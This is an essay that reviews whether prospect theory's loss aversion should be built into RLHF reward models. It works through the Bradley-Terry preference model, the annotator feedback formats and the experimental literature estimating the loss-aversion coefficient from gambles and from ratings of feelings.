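# Prospect theory, rating scales and the modelling of human preferences in reward learning

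## The question and the argument behind it

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published in 1979, describes how people value outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, rather than by the total wealth or welfare it leaves them with, and they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Reward learning is a family of AI methods in which a program learns from people's judgments how good an output is, and an AI system then trains on that learned measure. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models, which at first only continue a text, into assistants such as ChatGPT.

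Prospect theory bears on reward learning because the judgments used in training come from people. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, their judgments of an AI system's outputs may be biased in the same way, and a system trained on those judgments may learn the bias. Some researchers have concluded that the mathematics of reward learning should therefore model loss aversion. Whether they are right depends a good deal on measurement. Kahneman and Tversky inferred the extra weight of losses from choices between gambles, whereas annotators, the people who supply feedback on AI outputs, pick the better of two texts or mark a point on a short scale. It is an open question whether a weight estimated from gambles also holds for these tasks.

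### From a judgment to a trained model

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's requests. They then collect judgments of its outputs and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they train the language model further so that its outputs score well with the reward model.

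*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judgment. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date. The other begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." An annotator reads both and prefers the polite one. The reward model is trained only on a dataset of such judgments.

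The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward. But the annotator never gave a number, only a preference, so developers need an assumption that links the two. Nearly always they use the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry. Under this model the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends on the difference between their rewards:

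P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the polite response 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that an annotator prefers the polite response. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, which is about 0.2 if the annotator chose the polite response and about 1.7 if the annotator chose the curt one. An unexpected choice therefore changes the two rewards much more than an expected one.

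Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of how annotators judge responses. The annotator perceives each response's true reward plus some random error, and prefers the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula is therefore already a simple theory of human judgment. As Lambert points out, it depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability at 0.82. It has no reference point, and so no level below which a shortfall counts for more than an equal surplus above it.

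In the last step, developers train the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, to earn a high reward. The policy might drift into text that scores well but reads badly, so they subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales. If the starting model was equally likely to give the polite and the curt email advice and β is 0.5, a reward gap of 1.5 makes the polite response about 20 times as likely as the curt one. A gap of 3 makes it about 400 times as likely. The size of the rewards therefore matters as well as their order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly warns that policy training can magnify errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted.

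### Three kinds of feedback

Annotators give their judgments in several formats, and each bears differently on the question of gains and losses.

A single rating is a judgment of one item on an ordered scale. Lambert gives a five-point version in which 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Developers can train on such scores directly or convert them into preferences. UltraFeedback's developers, for instance, paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

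A graded comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better and by how much. The scale may run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", though some early work on language models used eight points, which rules out a tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses data in which the annotator chooses among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Without the grade, the judgment is the plain choice between A and B that Bradley and Terry devised their model for. Developers often discard the grade. Lambert notes that those who used the eight-point scale collected the degree of preference and then reduced it to a binary signal before fitting the reward model.

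Binary feedback records whether a person approves or disapproves of a single item, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply. It is easy to collect because users give it in passing.

Reward-learning papers use "Likert" for any answer on a short ordered scale, which can be misleading because the word then covers both single ratings and graded comparisons. A 5 may mean "excellent" on one form and "B is much better than A" on another. The difference matters for prospect theory, which defines losses relative to a reference point. In a comparison, the other response could serve as that point. Someone who rates a single response has to supply their own standard, perhaps the middle of the scale, the quality of the last few responses, or an expectation of what a good assistant would write. A thumbs-down shows that a response fell below the rater's standard, but not what that standard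 was.

### The value function

The formula that researchers usually borrow comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. It takes an outcome x, measured from the reference point, and returns its subjective value v(x):

v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x is a loss

The exponent α sets the curvature. At α = 1, the value of a gain or loss is proportional to its size. Below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before, so going from a $100 loss to a $200 loss hurts less than losing the first $100. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. The loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies the value of losses. At λ = 1, a loss hurts as much as an equal gain pleases. Above 1, the curve is steeper for losses than for gains and has a kink at the reference point.

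Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median α of 0.88 for both gains and losses, and a median λ of 2.25, from choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −129. Doubling the gain to $200 raises its value to about 106, an increase of 84 per cent rather than 100. The curvature is therefore mild, while the asymmetry between gains and losses is large. Because gains and losses have the same exponent, the ratio of 2.25 holds at every size. If the exponents differed, λ would give the ratio only at an outcome of exactly one unit, and λ would change if someone counted in cents instead of dollars.

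The reference point does as much work as either parameter. *The value function*, a textbook chapter on behavioural economics, has the example of a multi-millionaire who refuses an even bet to win $550 or lose $500. Measured against total wealth both amounts are trivial, and the bet is favourable, so the refusal looks odd. Measured from the status quo, with the 1992 medians, the gain is worth about 258 and the loss about −534, and the refusal is no surprise. (The full 1992 theory, cumulative prospect theory, also distorts the probabilities of uncertain outcomes. The sum here leaves that out.)

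In an economics experiment about money, x is known because the experimenter sets the amount, say $100, and only v has to be inferred. When an annotator rates an AI's advice about an email, there is no such known amount. The quality of the response, its distance from the annotator's reference point and the curve v are all unobserved, and the rating is the only evidence for any of them.

### The argument in five premises

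The case for putting prospect theory into reward learning draws on several literatures. Laid out in order, it runs:

1. When people choose, they weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.
2. When people rate outcomes, their ratings reveal the same value function.
3. The feedback that annotators give on AI outputs is a rating of this kind.
4. A reward model that ignores the asymmetry learns a distorted reward.
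5. The way to handle the distortion is to build a fitted value function into the model of feedback.

The argument needs all five, and each can fail while the others stand.

The claim about choices rests on experiments like those of Tversky and Kahneman, whose subjects accepted a 50-50 gamble only if the possible gain was at least twice the possible loss. That ratio might be smaller with other people or other stakes. If it is, ratings could still show a gain-loss asymmetry, a difference in the size of response to equal gains and losses, but its cause might have little to do with the loss aversion that economists measure.

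Even if the figure for choices is right, ratings may not follow the same curve. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, point out that the original value function was inferred from choice, and that evidence about feelings came later, from separate measurements. Someone deciding whether to take a gamble weighs a gain against a loss, but someone rating a single outcome need not weigh it against anything. Researchers do fit value functions to ratings. Azcona, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete, recurrent, and scalable patterns in human judgement underlie affective picture ratings*, asked people to rate photographs from −3 ("dislike very much") to +3 ("like very much"), and computed a loss-aversion measure from the results. But their curve relates the average rating of a category of pictures to how evenly the ratings are spread across that category.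 It doesn't involve sums of money, so their loss-aversion measure may not be the same quantity as the one inferred from choices.

Applying findings about ratings in general to annotators' feedback requires a further inference. A person who rates how it would feel to lose £10 imagines a loss of their own, whereas an annotator assesses a text, often for somebody else's use and under written instructions, and loses nothing if the text is bad. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write only that the asymmetry of prospect theory "may manifest in preferences". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that many annotations express no real preference at all. In its experiments on two feedback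 datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If many annotations express no real preference, a value function could describe people's feelings about money very well and still describe the training data poorly.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the worry about how feedback is turned into reward, for robots that move among pedestrians and sometimes collide with them. A learner that assumes people average over the possible outcomes will mistake their caution about risk for a fact about how much they value each outcome, and the reward it learns will mix up the two. This is plausible where outcomes are uncertain, but less obvious when people compare two finished texts. The value function always rises with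 x, so when two outcomes share a reference point, it changes the distance between them but not their order. A training method that discards distances might therefore discard much of the asymmetry too.

A reader can accept all this and still reject the proposed remedy. Tung and colleagues act on the last premise by placing the value function inside the Bradley-Terry formula and estimating its parameters together with the reward. Horter and colleagues also believe that biases in human judgment end up in the reward model, but they fit no value function. They have a language model estimate how likely each verdict is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they give suspect verdicts less weight. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds prospect theory into the objective used to train the language model itself. None of the three proposals settles whether people weigh losses more heavily than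 gains because they misreport what they value or because losses matter more to them. There is reason to remove the asymmetry in the first case, but in the second, removing it would distort a reward that describes people correctly.

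## Loss aversion measured from choices

The first premise of the argument is that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains when they make choices, meaning that λ is about 2. Researchers infer λ from the gambles people accept and reject, so the estimate depends partly on which gambles they offer and what they assume about the rest of the value function.

### From gambles to a coefficient

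Experimenters can measure λ only with gambles that mix a gain with a loss. In a choice between two losses, λ multiplies both and cancels out. They therefore offer coin tosses in which heads wins one amount and tails loses another. They hold the loss fixed and vary the gain to find the indifference point, where the person has no preference between playing and not playing.

Take a possible loss of $100, which has a value of about −129 with the 1992 medians (α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25). Heads and tails are equally likely, so for a person who gives the two chances equal weight, the gain G has to be worth 129:

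G^0.88 = 2.25 × 100^0.88, so G = 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88) ≈ 251

The $251 is more than $225 because the value function is curved. An experimenter estimating λ from the $251 therefore needs to know the curvature. If this person's value function were a straight line, the same indifference point would imply a λ of 2.51.

Equal weight for the two chances is also an assumption, since cumulative prospect theory allows a 50 per cent chance of a gain to count for more or less than a 50 per cent chance of a loss. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, describe someone with a straight-line value function who weights the chance of the gain at 0.5 and the chance of the loss at 0.4. This person is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss for equal stakes, and so seems to have no loss aversion, but has a λ of 1.25.

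People are also inconsistent. When Bleichrodt and L'Haridon repeated choices that were close to the indifference point, their subjects gave the same answer about 80 per cent of the time. Many experimenters therefore collect dozens of choices from each subject and fit a model to all of them. In the accept-reject task, a popular design, each subject typically accepts or rejects between 64 and 256 coin tosses. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, set out a model for such data, with a straight-line value function for simplicity:

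P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + s(gain − λ × loss)))

Here s is the person's sensitivity to the amounts, and b, the bias, is their inclination to accept or refuse gambles regardless of the amounts. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of b, s and λ that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Developers fit reward models to annotators' preferences by the same method, using the same logistic curve.

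The median coefficients from one of Walasek and Stewart's earlier experiments were a bias of 0.22, a weight of 0.97 on each dollar of gain and a weight of 1.22 on each dollar of loss. Dividing 1.22 by 0.97 gives a λ of 1.26. A person with these coefficients would accept a coin toss to win $12 or lose $10 about 41 per cent of the time, and one to win $14 or lose $10 about 83 per cent of the time.

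### The figure of 2.25 and the meta-analyses

Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 came from 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who chose between lotteries in three sessions. No money depended on their answers. Tversky and Kahneman reported the median but not the mean or any measure of spread. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, point out that finance researchers have continued to use the figure in their simulations.

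In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) gathered 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 papers in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. They give a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That range excludes both 1, which would mean no loss aversion, and 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate.

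The range is narrow because it describes uncertainty about the average. Single estimates run from 0.04 to 23.46, though about 94 per cent are above 1. If the true averages of different papers follow the distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted, 95 per cent of them lie between roughly 0.9 and 3.8. In the online appendix, Brown and colleagues attribute more than 99 per cent of the variation to real differences between estimates rather than sampling error. But the features of study design that they recorded, such as the type of subject, type of payment and method of questioning, explained only about 14 per cent of those differences.

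Estimates of λ also depend on whether a paper reports the mean or the median. A few people in any sample have a very high λ, which raises the mean but has little effect on the median. Where papers gave both figures for the same subjects, Brown and colleagues found that the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 is a median, so it is fairer to compare it with other medians, which average 1.73 in the appendix's main model. The gap between the 1992 figure and later work is therefore wider than the headline mean suggests.

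Publication bias could have raised all these figures, since researchers who find no loss aversion may struggle to publish the result or never write it up. Brown and colleagues looked for signs of this but did not calculate a corrected mean. They plotted each estimate against its precision. Without bias, the imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the average. Instead, the plot had many large, imprecise estimates but few small, imprecise ones, and a cluster of very precise estimates close to 1. One explanation is that the true λ is about 1 and journals have favoured larger values. Brown and colleagues think a statistical artefact is more likely, because λ cannot fall below zero and low estimates therefore tend to have small standard errors. The cluster also disappears among papers that reported quartiles instead of standard errors.

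Brown and colleagues also compared published papers with working papers. The working papers' estimates were about 0.27 lower, or roughly 1.7, though the difference could be due to chance. They treat 1.7 as a lower bound on the true average, reasoning that the truth must lie between the published and unpublished figures. That follows only if the 20 unpublished papers they found resemble the studies that nobody wrote up, which can't be checked.

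Other reanalyses have produced lower estimates. Brown and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis by Neumann and Böckenholt, who pooled 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose between brands and arrived at 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between the studies. In 2018, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart obtained the raw data behind 19 estimates from published experiments with mixed gambles. They fitted one model, with equal curvature for gains and losses, to every dataset and found an average of 1.31. Nineteen is a small number, and the datasets varied a good deal, but using one model removes differences that arise only because researchers chose different formulas. Those differences may explain some of the gap between 1.31 and 1.96.

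### Dislike of losses or dislike of gambling

In the accept-reject task, a person who refuses most gambles may weigh losses heavily or may just dislike gambling. Suppose Ann accepts a coin toss whenever the gain is more than twice the loss, so her λ is 2 and her bias is zero. Ben weighs gains and losses equally, but he dislikes gambling and accepts only when the gain exceeds the loss by more than $6. An experimenter offers each of them the 100 coin tosses that combine gains and losses of $2, $4 and so on up to $20. Ann accepts 20 of them and is undecided about 5. Ben accepts 21 and is undecided about 7. Leaving aside the gambles on which either is undecided, they disagree about only three. If their answers contain a little randomness, fitting a model to Ben's answers can easily produce Ann's parameters, and vice versa.

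Walasek and Stewart tested how often this kind of confusion occurs. They simulated subjects with known values of λ, bias and sensitivity, had them respond to the same 100 gambles, and fitted the model to the responses. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate fell below 1.99 in 30 per cent of cases and above 2.62 in another 30 per cent. Errors in λ were correlated with errors in the bias, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. The model recovered the share of gambles a subject would accept almost perfectly, but an experimenter can count that share directly from the responses.

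Walasek and Stewart conclude that λ cannot be estimated reliably even in impractically large experiments. Their second simulation suggests the problem is less severe. With a true λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 when each simulated subject made 64 choices, 0.15 with 128 choices and 0.07 with 640. An experiment with 640 choices per person would therefore give a usable measurement, at least for people with a low λ, but few experiments on the task are that long. The first simulation suggests that larger values of λ are harder to recover.

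The scatter matters most for claims about individuals, such as a correlation between people's λ and their brain activity, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a group average. Leaving the bias out of the model, as many researchers do, is a more serious problem for the average. It amounts to setting b to zero, so the model can fit Ben's refusals only with a λ well above 1. Some of the loss aversion reported in the literature may therefore be a reluctance to gamble.

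### Dollars and cents

When gains and losses have different exponents, λ depends on the unit of money, and the effect can be large. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and λ is 2.25 with money in dollars. Losing $1 is then 2.25 times as bad as winning $1 is good. For $100 the ratio is 2.25 × 100^0.9 / 100^0.8, or about 3.57, which would be the value of λ if money were measured in hundreds of dollars.

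If the experimenter enters the same data in cents, λ becomes the ratio at one cent, which is 2.25 × 0.01^0.1, or 1.42. The change of unit divides λ by 1.58, although the person's choices are the same. A λ of 1.5 in dollars would become 0.95 in cents, so someone who seemed averse to losses would now seem slightly keen on gambling.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by setting the two exponents equal. In *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory*, Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues object that this is done for convenience and may contradict the data. In their own data from farmers in Ghana, they rejected equal exponents for the power function. They also mention two studies in which researchers let the exponents differ and estimated a λ below 1. They instead calculate the ratio at many payoff sizes and average the results, giving more weight to the sizes that matter most in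 practice. By this measure, most of the farmers were mildly loss averse, and more so as the payoffs grew.

The problem is probably modest on average. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates of prospect theory's other parameters, and their averages imply exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With those exponents, measuring money in cents instead of dollars changes λ by a factor of about 1.2. In Brown and colleagues' collection, estimates of λ that allowed unequal exponents were only slightly lower than the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

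A modeller can still go wrong by combining parameters from different sources. Suppose we combine the mean λ of 1.955 with exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, again giving the two chances equal weight. If the amounts are in dollars, a possible loss of $100 requires a possible gain of about $358, far more than the $251 that follows from the 1992 medians, even though λ is lower. If the amounts are in cents, the required gain is $471. Neither figure describes anybody, because a value of λ has meaning only together with the exponents and the unit from the same fit.

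### Measurement without an assumed curve

It is possible to measure loss aversion without choosing a formula for the value function at all. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, did so with 48 economics students in France. The central step is a chain of three indifference points. It begins with a sure loss:

1. Find a larger loss such that a coin toss between that loss and nothing is exactly as bad as the sure loss.
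2. Find a gain such that a coin toss between that gain and the larger loss is exactly as good as nothing.
3. Find the sure gain that is exactly as good as a coin toss between the gain in step 2 and nothing.

Whatever weights the person gives to a 50 per cent chance cancel, so the sure gain at the end of the chain is as good as the sure loss at the beginning was bad. The two amounts can be compared directly in money, which removes the problems of curvature, probability weighting and units. The chain also gives some protection against confusing Ann with Ben. A constant dislike of gambling would enter all three steps and, on balance, make the final gain too small, which would understate loss aversion.

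At the median, gains were about 1.93 times as large as the matching losses, and the ratio was nearly the same for small and large amounts. The choices were hypothetical, and the sums, with losses of up to 100,000 francs, were large for students with a monthly income of 8,000 francs. One of the consistency checks also failed. Still, the method produced a ratio near 2 without having λ built into it.

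However, the ratio depends on the definition of loss aversion. Economists have proposed several, and Abdellaoui and colleagues applied five of them to the same students' answers.

| What the coefficient compares | Median coefficient | Loss-averse students, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a loss with the value of an equal gain | 1.69 | 39 |
| The slope of the curve at a loss with its slope at an equal gain | 1.48 | 30 |
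| The slope just below the reference point with the slope just above it | 2.54 | 35 |
| The lowest value per franc among losses with the highest among gains | 0.74 | 15 |
| The lowest slope at any loss with the highest slope at any gain | 0.43 | 13 |

Two of the coefficients are below 1 because their definitions are very strict, requiring the curve to be steeper at every loss than at any gain, not because the students preferred losses. Even the 1992 value function fails such a test over a wide enough range, since its slope at a loss of $1,000 is slightly lower than its slope at a gain of $1. The other three definitions are all in serious use, and they give coefficients from 1.48 to 2.54 for the same people on the same day. The slope at the reference point is the purest measure in theory, because it separates loss aversion from curvature, but it was by far the most erratic, with a mean of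 8.27 and a median of 2.54.

### Whether small losses count

Several critics, among them Ert and Erev, Gal and Rucker, and Zeif and Yechiam, argue that whether loss aversion appears depends on the details of the experiment. In one of Ert and Erev's experiments, which Bleichrodt and L'Haridon recount, 78 per cent of subjects chose to get nothing rather than toss a coin to win or lose 100 shekels, about $30. When the stake was 10 shekels, only 52 per cent did.

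The wording of a bet also affects measured loss aversion. Most people refuse a bet with an even chance of winning €2,000 or losing €500, which economists often explain by loss aversion. When Ert and Erev rewrote the bet as an abstract choice between a lottery and a sure zero, 78 per cent took the lottery. They also found more loss aversion when subjects worked through long lists of choices. Some designs guarantee a finding of loss aversion. Balcombe and colleagues cite an influential field experiment whose set-up could only produce a loss-aversion estimate above 1.

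Bleichrodt and L'Haridon replied with an experiment. They accepted the critics' data but disputed the inference, because a preference between nothing and an even bet reflects probability weighting and curvature as well as loss aversion. They used a method similar to the three-step chain on students in Rotterdam, of whom 242 gave usable answers. One group considered gains and losses of around €10, and the other considered amounts 200 times as large. Median coefficients ranged from 1.24 to 1.46 across groups and definitions, and all were significantly above 1. They were slightly lower for the small stakes, but the difference was not significant in the comparison between individuals.

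This is good evidence that loss aversion doesn't vanish at €10. But Ert and Erev's smaller stake was worth about €2.50, and Bleichrodt and L'Haridon acknowledge that the effect might fade somewhere between the two. Their subjects also played for imaginary money, while some of Ert and Erev's could lose real money from a sum they had received beforehand. The experiment provides no new evidence on the effects of wording or choice lists, because Bleichrodt and L'Haridon deliberately avoided the features that Ert and Erev had found to increase loss aversion. Avoiding them may be one reason their coefficients are low. They think a coefficient of 2.25 is probably too high and a value at or slightly below 1.5 more plausible.

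### What the first premise can claim

Most people who choose between gambles for money want the possible gain to be larger than the possible loss. This finding does not depend on assumptions about curvature and probability weighting, and it holds for hypothetical stakes from about €10 to €2,000. The ratio in the premise, "about twice", is a fair summary of the published estimates taken together, but the more careful reanalyses and the Rotterdam experiment suggest a lower ratio, around 1.3 to 1.5. A cautious version of the premise would be that λ is usually between 1.3 and 2.

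That range describes groups, and individuals within them differ. In the Rotterdam experiment, between 17 and 29 per cent of subjects weighed gains more heavily than losses at the reference point, depending on the stakes and on whether they knew the odds. Treating λ = 2.25 as a constant in a model of human judgment therefore means relying on a high estimate from 25 students and getting the direction of the asymmetry wrong for a substantial minority of people. The evidence is also mostly about money, which was the reward in 83 per cent of the studies that Brown and colleagues analysed. It gives reason to look for a gain-loss asymmetry in other kinds of judgment, but not to assume its size.

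## Value functions fitted to ratings of feelings

Kahneman and Tversky inferred the value function from choices, but they also offered it as a description of feelings. In 1979 they wrote that losing a sum of money seems to aggravate people more than gaining the same sum pleases them. If they were right, ratings of how gains and losses feel should follow the same curve, which flattens as the amounts grow and is steeper for losses than for gains. Psychologists have tested this mostly by asking people to rate wins and losses of money.

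### Feelings and choices in the same people

In *Models of Affective Decision Making* (2016), Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues measured feelings and choices in the same people, using the same sums of money. They recruited 59 volunteers in London and analysed data from 56. Each volunteer started with £12, and the outcomes of two randomly chosen trials changed how much they took home.

In each trial of the feelings task, the volunteer saw a stake, such as winning £10 or losing £10, and picked one of two geometric shapes. One shape carried the stake and the other carried nothing. No shape appeared twice, so volunteers could not learn from earlier trials which one to pick. The stakes ran from £0.20 to £12. Volunteers rated their feelings on a scale from "extremely unhappy" to "extremely happy". In half of the blocks they rated their expected feelings before choosing a shape, and in the other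 half they rated their actual feelings after learning the outcome.

The experimenters needed a baseline to turn a rating into a change of feeling. They tried the midpoint of the scale, the person's previous rating, and the person's rating of the matching zero outcome (for a £10 win, failing to win £10). The last baseline gave the best fit, though all three led to the same conclusions.

Charpentier and colleagues then fitted ten candidate functions to each person's ratings. In the simplest, feeling is proportional to the amount of money. Others add a curve, or let gains and losses have different slopes or different exponents. Four straight-line versions include a jump at zero, in case any win at all gives a burst of pleasure that could pass for curvature. To compare the ten, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra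 parameter. The same function won for expected and for experienced feelings:

F(x) = βx^ρ if x is a gain

F(x) = −β(−x)^ρ if x is a loss

This feeling function has the form of the 1992 value function with λ fixed at 1 and an added factor, β, that converts pounds into points on the rating scale. The exponent ρ averaged 0.51 for expected feelings and 0.43 for experienced ones, so feelings flattened much faster than value does in the 1992 function. Doubling a win from £5 to £10 raises the expected feeling by only 43 per cent and the experienced feeling by 34 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for value in the 1992 function. Some of this extra curvature may arise because the rating scale, unlike money, has a top and a bottom.

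The lower exponent for experienced feelings means that people overestimated how strongly they would react, and the overestimate grew with the stakes. With the average parameters, winning £1 has an expected effect of 0.86 points and an experienced effect of 0.82. For £10, the expected effect is 2.79 points and the experienced effect is 2.18. The overestimate was the same for losses as for gains.

A single β was enough for both gains and losses. The scoring method penalises extra parameters, so it could have missed a small difference in slope, but a direct comparison of the ratings also found no evidence of one (p = 0.92). The sample gave an 85 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. The study could have missed a much smaller asymmetry, but it would probably have detected one near the 1992 coefficient of 2.25.

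### Where the loss aversion went

The same volunteers were loss averse when they gambled. In a separate task each made about 300 choices between a 50-50 gamble and a sure amount. Some gambles mixed a gain with a loss, and the sure alternative was then £0. Others involved only gains or only losses. Charpentier and colleagues predicted the choices from the fitted feelings:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_G F(G) + w_L F(L) − w_S F(S)))

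G, L and S are the possible gain, the possible loss and the sure amount, and the feelings about the gain and the loss are multiplied by their probability of one half. The three weights measure how much each feeling counts in the decision. The weight on losses was larger than the weight on gains. If people were loss averse only because losses feel worse, F would capture the whole effect and the two weights would be equal. People who put more weight on their feelings about losses relative to gains also tended to be more loss averse, with a correlation of 0.56 for expected feelings and 0.34 for experienced ones.

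The extra weight on losses can be smaller than the usual loss-aversion coefficient because the feeling function is curved. Suppose someone is indifferent about a coin toss to win £12 or lose £6. With a straight-line value function, their λ is 2. With an exponent of 0.51, winning £12 feels about 1.4 times as strong as losing £6 before losses are given extra weight, so a weight of about 1.4 on losses explains the same choice.

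The feelings predicted choices slightly better than the amounts of money did. In the working-paper version, *Models of affective decision-making*, the models based on feelings explain 31 per cent of the variation in choices, compared with 26 to 30 per cent for models based on value. This advantage appeared in 99 of 100 random splits of the data. The ratings therefore carried information about what people would choose, even though they did not show loss aversion.

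Charpentier and colleagues found significant extra weight on losses only in gambles that mixed a gain with a loss, not in gambles with only gains or only losses. The estimate for unmixed gambles is imprecise. For expected feelings, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in weights runs from −3.25 to 7.71, which includes the whole interval for mixed gambles, 1.67 to 5.71. Better evidence that the two kinds of gamble differ comes from a test comparing them, which was significant.

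Charpentier and colleagues suggest that a gain and a loss in the same gamble compete for attention, and that people attend more to the loss. They also allow that people may feel losses more strongly without reporting it. Either way, a person's rating of a single outcome would not reflect the loss aversion the person shows when gambling. This counts against the second premise, which treats ratings as another measure of the same curve.

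### Losses judged against other losses

A defender of the premise can reply that the asymmetry in feelings is real but rating scales conceal it. McGraw, Larsen and colleagues, including Kahneman, made this case in *Comparing Gains and Losses* (2010). Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking in Judged Emotions*, recount the main demonstration. Participants imagined a gamble with even odds of winning or losing $200. They rated how they would feel about each outcome on a bipolar scale, which runs from a negative extreme through zero to a positive extreme. The two ratings were almost equally far from zero. But when participants were asked directly whether the win or the loss would feel more intense, or neither, most said the loss. These comparisons were also better than the ratings at predicting whether people would accept the gamble.

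McGraw and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the comparisons people make when they rate. Someone who calls a five-year-old tall means tall for a child. Similarly, people naturally rate a loss relative to other losses and a gain relative to other gains. So although −4 and +4 are equally far from zero on the scale, −4 may stand for a stronger feeling.

If this is right, dividing the slope for losses by the slope for gains doesn't give λ, because the two slopes are in different units. McGraw and colleagues addressed this by having people judge gains and losses on a common scale, either by comparing them directly or by rating each on a unipolar scale from "no effect" to "very large effect". *Is loss-aversion magnitude-dependent?* (Mukherjee, Sahay and colleagues, 2017) reports that McGraw and colleagues found loss aversion with both methods.

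Charpentier and colleagues tested this explanation in two further experiments. Volunteers rated a gain and a loss within the same trial in one experiment, and rated both on the same unipolar scale in the other. Losses still carried more weight in choices, but feelings about gains and losses were again symmetrical, so a common scale is not enough to produce an asymmetry in ratings.

The stakes may explain the difference. McGraw and colleagues used an imaginary $200, while Charpentier and colleagues used real sums of up to £12 and accept that an asymmetry might emerge at higher amounts. The direct comparison counts the people who find losses more intense but doesn't measure how much more intense they find them, so it can't supply a coefficient for a reward model. The result would look the same whether most people felt a loss 1.1 times or twice as strongly as a gain.

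### Small losses

Gains can feel stronger than losses when the sums are small enough. Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues (2007) reported this reversal in three experiments in *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*. As Mukherjee and colleagues describe the method, one group rated gains and another rated losses, on a scale from −100 to +100. Ratings were stronger for gains at amounts from €0.10 to €2, and stronger for losses at €50. Harinck and colleagues reason that people try to minimise displeasure and can talk themselves out of minding a small loss more easily than a large one.

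McGraw and colleagues' objection applies to this design because no participant judged a gain and a loss together. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the scales that McGraw's group had recommended. In their first experiment, 59 people in India imagined coin tosses for sums between 5 and 500 rupees and rated the effect of winning and of losing each sum on a five-point unipolar scale. The researchers estimated that 40 rupees bought about as much food as $2, so the largest stake was worth around $25.

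At 5 rupees, 31 per cent of participants rated the gain higher than the loss, and 5 per cent did the opposite. At 500 rupees, 10 per cent rated the gain higher and 29 per cent rated the loss higher. At both amounts, more than 60 per cent gave the two the same rating. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted straight lines to the ratings. The line for losses starts lower than the line for gains but rises faster, and the two cross at about 250 rupees.

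A second group made direct comparisons. At 5 rupees, 78 per cent said winning and losing would affect them equally. At 500 rupees, only 10 per cent said so, while 65 per cent said losing would affect them more and 25 per cent said winning would. Asking for a direct comparison therefore made a large difference at the higher stake, as McGraw and colleagues would expect, but did not produce loss aversion at the lower one.

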